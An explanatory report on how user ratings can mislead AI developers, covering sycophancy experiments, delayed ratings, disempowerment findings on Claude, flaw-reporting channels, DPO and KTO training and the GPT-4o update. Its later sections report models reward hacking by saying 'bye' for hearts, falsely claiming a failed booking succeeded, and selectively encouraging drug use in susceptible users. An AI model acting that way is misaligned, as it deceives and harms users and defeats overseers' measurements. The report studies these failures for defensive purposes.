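Participants rated the sycophantic advice higher, even though it made them less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after critical advice. They also trusted the sycophantic models more and often called them "objective" or "fair". Checking ratings against user retention wouldn't expose the problem, because participants also said they were more likely to use the sycophantic models again.

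In the second experiment, the researchers also told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the same text about 0.6 points lower when they believed an AI had written it, but the label made no significant difference to how much the text swayed them. Lower ratings are therefore not evidence that users rely less on the advice.

These experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, not with neutral advice, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the rating gap may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the advice, so they don't know who later apologised. In the third experiment, nobody established who was at fault, so some of the people who felt vindicated may have been in the right. The imagined disputes are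 stronger evidence on that point because the forum's members had agreed that the behaviour was wrong.

A developer can look for the same pattern in audited ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that light training on human preferences makes a model more sycophantic if the reward model, on average, scores answers that agree with a user's false belief above answers that correct it. As an early check, auditors can pick out thumbs-rated conversations in which the user stated something false and compare the approval rates for agreeing and correcting answers. If, say, 85% of agreeing answers got a thumbs-up but only 60% of correcting ones did, the ratings would be dangerous as training data, even if the table for all topics looked acceptable.

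### Asking again after the consequences

A user who rates advice on the spot is partly rating a prediction of how it will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who needs a television with 8K resolution. Suppose a suitable television is worth +1 to her and an unsuitable one −1. If the assistant has made her 90% sure that a model is suitable, she expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and rates the conversation accordingly. If the television lacks 8K, she gets −1. More confident sales talk can raise her expectation without improving the outcome, so *RLHS* proposes collecting the rating once the outcome is known.

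Researchers trained two versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, as shop assistants. A larger model played the customers and chose the better of two conversations. It chose as soon as the conversations ended for one version, but for the other it first saw a simulated consequence, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. They then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Each participant asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

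| Result | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit score was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. By this measure, the first assistant left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing, yet their immediate ratings were as high as the other group's. The shoppers couldn't see the products' features, so they couldn't tell a confident false claim from a true one. In one simulated conversation, a model trained on immediate judgments wrongly described two products as having 8K resolution.

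Hindsight was unusually easy in this setting because one hidden fact decided whether a purchase was good, the researchers revealed it within minutes, and the shoppers chose from prepared questions. Most advice has slower and messier consequences, and simulating them requires a model that predicts them well. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulation do limited harm, because the assistant's reply doesn't influence it and the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. That removes one bad incentive, but a simulator that wrongly treated thirty days' notice as lawful would still reward the answer that misled the tenant.

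Developers can avoid relying on a simulator by asking real users again later, but many won't reply. METR's survey got replies from only about 2% of the people it contacted by email, and METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each. That questionnaire was long, so a one-tap question to existing users should get a higher response rate. Suppose the invented assistant's developer waits two weeks, then asks the 2,000 users who answered its random prompts to rate the same answers again, and 400 reply. If 80% of those 400 approved at first and 60% approve now, the fall can't come from a change in who is rating, because the same people gave both ratings. The developer can also check whether the 400 first gave ratings similar to those of the other 1,600, but it can't check whether people who lost money in the meantime were more likely to reply.

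Delaying the rating doesn't help if the user never learns that the advice was wrong. If the tenant pays the increase and nobody mentions the sixty-day rule, she will be as satisfied after two weeks as she was at first. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' study changed their ratings because somebody told them the result. A developer whose audit has found the error could likewise send the tenant the correct notice period with the second question, and this might reach her in time to contest the increase. Delayed ratings also partly reflect luck, since a tenant with correct advice may still lose to a landlord who ignores the law.

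### When ratings do track outcomes

In the shopping experiment, immediate ratings correlated significantly with the benefit shoppers received among people who used the assistant trained on hindsight, but not among those who used the other assistant. The people and questions were of the same kind, so the difference probably came from the assistants' honesty. When an assistant describes the options truthfully, a satisfied shopper has usually found something suitable. A developer therefore can't assume that an audit of one version's ratings holds for the next version, especially if it trained the next version on the ratings.

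Ratings also indicate correctness better when users see the result before they rate. Suppose programmers run their code first, and then approve of 95% of the answers that work and 20% of those that fail. If 80% of answers work, overall approval is 80%, close to the 82% in the earlier example. But an answer with a thumbs-up now has a 95% chance of being correct, and one with a thumbs-down has a 20% chance. The two products would look almost the same on the dashboard, so the developer should audit topics separately and rely on thumbs only where the table supports it.

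Even when users can see the result, their ratings can mislead if the question invites them to judge something else. Participants in Mozannar and colleagues' study could test their code at any time, yet slow replies and irrelevant suggestions still seem to have lowered their opinion of a model that helped them. Asking "Did the code work?" would have kept those annoyances from affecting the answer. The developers in METR's study also knew whether they had finished their tasks, and went wrong only when they had to compare their speed with how fast they would have worked without AI, which they hadn't observed.

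It is harder to design a rating that corrects for a user's personal stake in the answer. A programmer usually wants to know that her code is broken, but someone describing a quarrel may want to hear that the other person started it. For questions like the second, having someone without a stake judge a sample of the answers matters more than how the rating is worded.

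## What user ratings can show about safety

Users report some safety problems. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025) found reviews of a companion chatbot that described sexual harassment and claims that it could watch users through their cameras, and that expressed worry about children using the app. Such complaints can be hard to find among ordinary ones. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) matched reviews of five companion apps to a list of problem behaviours. The most common match was poor performance, such as forgetting what the user had said, although some users called one app "predatory".

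These reviews came from users who had noticed a harm and disliked it. Ratings are much less informative when the user wants the harmful answer, doesn't notice the harm, or isn't the person harmed.

### Why users approve of unsafe answers

Some users praise jailbroken answers, and many dislike refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), chatbot users reacted worst to direct refusals and most mildly to partial compliance. Explaining a refusal helps a little. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, but people who saw no refusals were still slightly more satisfied overall. User approval is therefore likely to fall if a developer fixes a safety problem by making the model refuse more requests.

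Users may also fail to notice that an assistant is flattering them. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared an ordinary assistant with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. Users rated the objective version lowest for respect (3.66, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version), but they did not rate the ordinary assistant significantly differently from the sycophantic ones. Conversations were about equally long with all four, so measuring engagement would not have revealed the flattery either.

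It is unclear how many users notice sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) states that users are unlikely to notice it, citing *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026). But Noshin and colleagues studied Reddit discussions in which some people had detected sycophancy by comparing assistants or testing one for consistency, and such discussions can't show how many other users missed it. They also found that people facing trauma or isolation often wanted affirming answers.

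Finally, the harm may fall on someone other than the user. If the assistant helps the tenant write a message that falsely accuses her landlord of fraud, she may be delighted with it, and the landlord has no way to rate the response.

### Approval of potentially disempowering conversations

*Who's in Charge?* provides the most direct evidence on whether ratings reflect such harms. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion.

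The researchers applied the same classifiers to 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025, 79.8% of them with a thumbs-up. They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had drafted. The table combines these results with the frequencies in Anthropic's summary of the study.

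| Kind of distortion | Example of severe potential | Frequency of severe potential | Approval with moderate or severe potential | Approval with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | The user relies on Claude for moral judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | The user lets Claude make many decisions across their life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

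In severe cases of belief distortion, Claude endorsed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or government agencies were conspiring against them, or that they had a divine mission, often with words such as "CONFIRMED". Most users who seemed to have acted on such beliefs still held them, which would explain why they still approved of Claude's responses. But users who had sent partners or relatives messages written by Claude sometimes came back to say that the message "wasn't me".

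The contrast between these groups is plausible, but it partly results from how the classifiers identified them. They identified distorted actions partly by expressions of regret, and a user who regrets taking advice is likely to press thumbs-down. They identified distorted beliefs partly by statements such as "you've opened my eyes", which are compliments. The result for value judgments is weaker still, because the researchers found no actual cases in the 1.5 million conversations and had no confirmed examples to check that classifier against.

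The higher approval of conversations with disempowerment *potential* doesn't have this problem, and the researchers found the same pattern across topics. However, they treated each rating as a judgment of the whole conversation, so they couldn't tell whether the user liked the distorting part or something else. They also didn't know how users would have rated a different answer. Someone who asked Claude whether her partner was manipulative might have approved of a more careful answer just as readily, and only an A/B test of the two kinds of answer could settle that.

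Conversations with potential for distortion also don't necessarily cause harm. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to a measurably sycophantic model made people's choices more accurate on average when there was a correct answer. The study of Claude shows that users often approve of conversations that carry a risk, but it doesn't show how many of those conversations hurt anyone.

Even so, rising approval is not evidence of improving safety. In the rated conversations, the share of thumbs-up rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also rose over that period, although it stayed below 10%. The researchers couldn't determine why. One possible explanation is that users may have had fewer basic failures to complain about as models became more capable, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those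 they rated. Whatever the cause, a dashboard that tracked only approval would not have shown the increase in disempowerment potential.

*Who's in Charge?* also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 conversations designed to invite disempowering answers and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. They then generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing the highest-scoring answers barely changed the share that were disempowering. The reward model was therefore less biased towards such answers than the thumbs ratings had suggested, but it didn't protect against them.

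### Too few cases to move an average

Even if every affected user complained, severe cases would be too rare to show up in an approval rate. The study found severe potential for belief distortion in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, the invented assistant's one million weekly conversations would include

1,000,000 × 0.00076 = 760 severe cases.

If these users rate as often as everyone else, they give about eight of the 10,000 weekly thumbs ratings. Even at five times that rate, they would give only about 38.

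Suppose a new version triples the number of severe cases, from eight to 24 per 10,000 rated conversations. If all 16 additional users pressed thumbs-down, overall approval would fall from 80% to about 79.87%. Detecting that fall in an A/B test would take about 1.5 million ratings for each version, or nearly six years of the assistant's ratings. If all 16 pressed thumbs-up instead, approval would rise by 0.03 percentage points, making the more dangerous version look slightly better.

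The figure of 760 is uncertain. The researchers checked their main classifiers against one person's ratings of 50 conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same severity rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is reasonable agreement, but 50 conversations are far too few to rule out a false alarm rate of one in 2,000, which would account for 500 of the 760 cases. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

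### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

A developer can at least avoid combining safety and satisfaction in one number. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers label answers from two versions of the assistant:

| Label | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 85% | 88% |
| Harmful | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A single question about overall quality would probably favour the new version. Separate labels show the developer that it gives helpful answers three percentage points more often and harmful answers half a point more often. The new version is better only if preventing one harmful answer is worth less than six additional helpful ones. That may be true if the harm is a rude remark, but not if it is encouragement to stop taking medication, so the harm label should also record severity. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.5% from one of 1.0% takes about 4,700 labelled answers per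 version.

Users can label how helpful a response is, but their labels for harm may be unreliable. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, participants also judged whether the chatbot's response was ethically appropriate. The way it responded, for example by complying or refusing, accounted for about 22% of the variation in their answers, while the user's intent accounted for only 0.04%. Their ratings of satisfaction, helpfulness and perceived compliance were also correlated. Asking users about harm may therefore yield mostly the same information as asking them about helpfulness.

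Trained reviewers should label harm without seeing the user's rating. They need an option to mark harm to people outside the conversation, and a separate label for needless refusals, since an assistant could otherwise score perfectly on safety by refusing everything. Harm labels and user ratings will sometimes conflict, as Meta found with its safety reward and its reward for predicted hearts, and the developer then has to decide how to trade one off against the other.

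### A report button and a reply

Safety reports need their own button, as Frik and colleagues recommend. The button can open a form with a few plain categories, such as dangerous advice, harassment, privacy and harm to another person, followed by an optional comment.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, describe a longer form for researchers and others who report flaws in AI systems. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

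- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could somebody with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The first two answers determine which questions follow. If the third answer is "yes", the form stops the ordinary report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal. The form has up to 30 fields but requires only six, so a reporter with little time can still send something useful.

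A button inside the product can spare users much of this work. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the person accessed it and where the person was, but most existing forms ask only for the model's name. The assistant's software already has the first three and could attach them automatically.

The developer should also confirm receipt of each report and later tell the reporter what it decided. In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users of AI companions who had tried to report harm described deflection, blame or silence. These accounts can't show how common poor replies are, but people who get no answer have little reason to report again. The invented assistant's 200 safety reports a week would be few enough for people to read and answer. A reply could also tell the tenant that the thirty-day figure was wrong, which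 she wouldn't learn from a correction to the model.

### How existing reporting channels perform

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, from developers, security organisations and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or didn't know which one to use. Only three of the systems accept anonymous reports, and only one gives guidance on child sexual abuse material. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields.

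Some attacks work on models from many companies, but there is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Researchers who discover such an attack often have to fill in a separate form for each company or leave the others uninformed. Longpre and colleagues conclude that AI flaw reporting "is not working at present" and is decades behind flaw reporting for ordinary software.

That verdict is based on the design of the forms and the experience of experts, not on counts of reports or how quickly developers fix the flaws. The evidence that the channels are hard to find is still persuasive, because ordinary users are unlikely to find a form that specialists have missed. *FLARE-AI* lets people send one report to several organisations. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found, and their comments led to improvements, but the effect of *FLARE-AI* on reporting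 rates is still unknown.

Without a good official channel, people complain in public. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how public complaints exposed the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Users posted examples of ChatGPT endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking medication, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after its release. The fault was easy to demonstrate, affected many kinds of user and produced entertaining posts. Meanwhile, Reddit users were describing relatives with "spiritual delusions" that seemed to come from long conversations with ChatGPT, but their accounts got no comparable response. Dai and colleagues suggest that Reddit was worse at showing how widespread the problem was, though they acknowledge that the delusions were also harder to fix than a faulty update.

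### From single reports to patterns

An organization can answer every report it receives and still miss a pattern across them. Dai and colleagues compare two American systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints to banks, which must respond to each one. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System exists to detect side effects that people report unusually often. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation in individual patients after COVID-19 vaccination, and later analysis of the system's reports showed that the risk was concentrated in younger men.

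A developer can look for the same kind of excess in user reports. Suppose the invented assistant normally gets four reports a week about dangerous medical advice, and one week it gets 12. If reports arrive independently, the chance of 12 or more in an ordinary week is about 0.09%. A developer that watches 20 categories with the same usual number of reports would see about one such false alarm a year, so it could investigate every alarm. Thumbs-down counts would not reveal the change, because eight more would be too few to notice among the usual 2,000 a week.

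An excess of reports is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how often the harm occurs. A news story can prompt people to report something that has been happening for months, and users may not report a harm they don't recognise. Dai and colleagues suggest verifying a subset of reports to learn more about who reports and why.

### Channels for people who are not users

A report button inside the assistant doesn't help people affected by someone else's conversations, such as the landlord or a woman whose husband believes ChatGPT has chosen him for a sacred task. Dai and colleagues propose accepting reports from everyone a system affects, including users' friends and relatives, patients whose doctors use AI to write notes, and people whose loan applications an algorithm has rejected. These people need a public web form that works without an account.

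Their evidence will often be incomplete. A wife may be able to describe what the AI has told her husband over two weeks but have no transcript, so a form that requires one would exclude her. The developer can't show her his conversations or assume her account is right. It can still record the product, the dates and the kind of harm, send her advice on getting help, and check whether other people are reporting the same thing.

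AI can harm organisations that don't use it, for example when an agent breaks into their systems. The law may not ensure that anyone reports such an incident. Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI.

### Random audits

To find harms that nobody reports, a developer has to examine conversations that nobody complained about. Reading a random sample is inefficient because, at the study's rate, 1,000 conversations would contain fewer than one severe case of belief distortion on average, and there would be a 47% chance of finding none.

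Sampling by topic helps reviewers find relevant cases. *Who's in Charge?* found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software. Reviewers who read 500 conversations on each topic would find about 40 cases in the first group and fewer than five in the second.

A classifier can narrow the search further, but most of its flags will be false if the harm is rare. Suppose one catches 90% of the assistant's 760 weekly severe cases and wrongly flags 1% of all other conversations. It would flag 684 real cases and about 10,000 false ones, so only 6% of its flags would be correct. It would still be useful, because reviewers who read 200 flagged conversations would find about 13 severe cases, while 200 chosen at random would probably contain none.

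Larger samples also let outsiders study rare harms. In 2026 Anthropic let researchers at Stanford and Oxford each analyse about 250,000 Claude conversations through a tool designed to protect users' privacy. If 0.076% of conversations involved severe belief distortion, a sample of that size would contain about 190 cases.

Finding the cases a classifier misses is harder. In the example, the 76 missed cases would be spread among 989,000 unflagged conversations, or about one in 13,000, so reviewers could read for weeks without finding any. User reports can help show how many it misses. If reviewers confirm 20 reported cases and the classifier flagged only 12, it missed 40% of them, far more than the expected 10%. But this check covers only harms that somebody noticed. To test for unnoticed harms, the developer can write conversations in which a contented user is being misled and count how many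 the classifier flags.

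## Using ratings to train models and approve releases

Developers can use ratings to train a model to write more of the answers that users approve of, and can release a new version because users rated it above the old one. Ratings need to be more accurate for training than for a dashboard. If users tend to approve of flattery, a dashboard will be slightly wrong, but a model trained on their ratings will learn to flatter.

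### Training directly on pairs or thumbs

Two common methods train a language model on human judgments without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairwise comparisons. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses binary ratings, and takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. Both methods keep a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference, and calculate for each answer

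r(x, y) = log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here x is the conversation so far and y is the answer. The model in training gives that answer the probability π(y | x), and the reference model gives it π_ref(y | x). Before training, r is zero, and it becomes positive if training makes the answer more likely or negative if less likely.

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write the DPO loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, as

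loss = −log σ(β[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)])

where y_w is the winning answer and y_l the losing one. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much a given change in r counts. Suppose a tenant chose the sixty-day answer over the thirty-day one, and β is 0.1. At the start both values of r are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training raises r to 5 for the sixty-day answer and lowers it to −5 for the other, the loss falls to −log σ(1) ≈ 0.31.

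KTO needs only one answer and its thumb. *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a related method, gives the loss as

thumbs-up: λ_D [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

thumbs-down: λ_U σ(β(r − z₀))

The reference point z₀ measures how far the model has moved overall from the reference model. A thumbs-up trains the model to raise the likelihood of that answer by more than this overall shift, and a thumbs-down does the opposite. A developer can balance the two kinds of rating by adjusting λ_D, the weight on thumbs-up, and λ_U, the weight on thumbs-down. The invented assistant gets 8,000 thumbs-up and 2,000 thumbs-down a week, so setting λ_D to 1 and λ_U to 4 would give both groups the same total weight.

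*KTO* (2024) introduced the method. In its experiments, binary ratings trained models at least as well as comparisons did. This suits developers, who collect far more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than comparisons. But neither formula accounts for whether an answer is true, so KTO would reinforce the wrong answer the tenant received.

### Training a model to predict ratings

The alternative is to train a reward model first. For comparisons, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena applies to votes, but with a score for each answer instead of each model. For thumbs, the reward model predicts a probability p that the user will approve, and its loss is

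loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

where s is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. If the reward model predicts 90% approval, the loss is 0.11 when the user approves and 2.30 when she doesn't, so training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

A reward model can score answers that nobody has rated, but it goes out of date. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the character chatbots it offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A reward model trained on annotators' choices up to November 2024 correctly predicted 62% of their December choices between replies to logged conversations and 55% of the choices they made while chatting. Guessing would give 50%. Adding the December data to its training raised these figures to 74% and 67%.

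The same work suggests that, for subjective qualities like these, repeated judgments are more useful in the test set than in the training data. Three annotators compared each pair of replies. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair did as well as one trained only on unanimous labels, with both predicting about 71% of unanimous choices in the test set. But when the test set also used single labels, training seemed to bring almost no improvement over the untrained model.

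### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Meta has also published an unusually detailed test of training on ordinary users' reactions. Han and colleagues used the hearts, or "Love" reactions, that people put on about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They chose hearts partly because they were linked to retention. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

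These effects are small. If half of all users normally came back, 8% higher odds would raise that share to about 52%. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but people who enjoy talking to chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often, so it doesn't show that earning more hearts would help a chatbot keep more users.

The researchers trained a reward model on one million messages, 100,000 of which had a heart reaction. Hearts were about a hundred times as common in the training data as in real use, so the model's predictions are far too high as probabilities, though still useful for ranking answers. The researchers treated the other 900,000 messages as negative examples, although many users who like a message never react to it.

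To test the reward model, the team used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates of hearts they received in A/B tests. Even with only ten versions, the 95% interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99. However, Meta had not trained any of these versions to earn hearts, and a reward model that predicts reactions to ordinary chatbots well can still fail on one that has learned to exploit its mistakes.

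Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three also weighted a helpfulness reward at 0.7 and a safety reward at 0.3. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | About 1,000 | About 1,100 | About 1,280 |
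| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain is well supported, with a 95% interval from 19% to 37%. The smaller gain has an interval from 1% to 19%, but the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Since one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, the true interval is wider and the smaller gain might be due to chance.

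Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts. Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model gave low scores even to justified refusals. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of its training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones. The helpfulness and safety scores came from other reward models, so a 16% fall doesn't mean that 16% of users got worse help.

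The goodbyes are an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. The chatbot learned to end conversations, sometimes with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" With a weight of 0.3, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts.

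Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, but the lower-weight version also seems to show some, since it said "bye" almost three times as often as the version trained without hearts. In one of their examples, it answers a greeting by saying how nice it was to chat and wishing the user a wonderful day. The gains in hearts were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer tone may be part of what people want.

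### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

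Suppose the main reward scores flattering answers 0.3 points lower than frank ones, while a thumbs reward and a second new reward each score them 0.2 points higher. With either new reward alone, frank answers still lead by 0.1. With both, flattering answers lead by 0.1, and training starts to favour them. A team that tests each change separately would miss this shift.

The update did well in tests on fixed sets of prompts, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Under the company's Model Spec, the model was not supposed to be sycophantic, but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release. It put the users' approval ahead of the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

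The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI saw problems with the model's behavior, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help with advice that users come to regret, but less with flattery they continue to enjoy. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to sycophantic models.

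OpenAI made more useful promises in its fuller account, published on May 2. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to expert testers, and let some users try updates early if they wanted to give feedback. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test results were good.

OpenAI's account is good evidence about how the company made its decision, but weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment in which it removed only the thumbs reward. The company says user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

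### When training amplifies sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues work out mathematically when training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They start from a standard result. If a developer trains a model to raise its reward while staying close to the original, the ideal outcome is

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

In this formula, unlike in DPO and KTO, a larger β means stronger training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. If agreeing answers all earn a reward of 1, corrections all earn 0, and β is 1, the new share of agreeing answers is

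0.3e / (0.3e + 0.7) ≈ 54%.

With β at 2, the agreement rate rises to 76%. But if the original model agreed only 2% of the time, training with β at 1 would raise the rate to just 5%. The danger is greatest where the original model was already unsure whether to agree.

Average rewards reliably indicate which answers training will make more common only when training is light. Under stronger training, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh the rest. Suppose corrections all earn 0.5, while 10% of agreeing answers earn 3 and the rest earn 0. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, so the reward model seems to favour honesty. Under light training (β = 0.1), the share of agreeing answers falls slightly, from 30% to 29.7%. Under stronger training (β = 1), it rises to 43%, because the few agreeing answers that scored 3 become much more common. A reward that looks safe in a short training run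 may therefore not be safe in a longer one.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers added a user's false belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers also sampled several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average and fell on the others. The prompts were artificial, so the percentages may not hold for real conversations, but the experiment supports the predicted mechanism.

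The reward models in Shapira and colleagues' study had learned from comparisons, often by people who hadn't written the prompts. Thumbs ratings may be worse, because nearly all of them come from people rating answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that these people reward agreement more, since they are more likely to share a mistake in the question, but they haven't tested this. The same concern applies to training on follow-up messages.

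They also calculate the smallest correction that would keep sycophancy from rising above its original level. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers. In the first example the penalty is 1, which makes the rewards for the two kinds of answer equal and keeps agreement at 30%. To apply the penalty, the developer has to detect both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees with them. A model could learn to exploit errors in the detector, for instance by endorsing a false belief through omission.

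### Harm aimed at a few susceptible users

Training on ratings can also teach a model to treat some users differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama 3 model with KTO on ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most scenarios, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways of getting approval.

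In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users with a problem such as drug use asked for advice. They approved of replies that encouraged the behavior, so the assistant learned to encourage it.

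Most people wouldn't reward such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the advice scenario with a group in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still tell them apart when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

A developer would have trouble noticing this. If the invented assistant had such users in 2% of its conversations, and flattery raised their approval from 80% to 95%, overall approval would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, which would look like a small improvement. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as it had before training.

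The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking scenario, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about bookings but began to talk people out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather, which the filter had more trouble recognising as harmful.

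These results show that such behaviour can occur, but they don't measure how often. The researchers chose scenarios in which they expected trouble, and they describe one of them as unrealistic. They also used language models to play the users and included descriptions that gave the assistant convenient clues about whom it could influence. But real conversations and memory features also contain clues about a user's character, and larger models from another family learned similar behaviour. A developer that trains on ratings should test its model on conversations with the kinds of users who gave them, including dependent and distressed people, rather than rely on general benchmarks.

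### Capped weights, independent rewards and measurement

The simplest protection is to limit how much ratings influence training. In Han and colleagues' experiment, a weight of 0.1 produced about a third of the gain in hearts and a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. A low weight reduces the damage, but the reward still favours the same behaviour, and the right weight for one model may be wrong for another.

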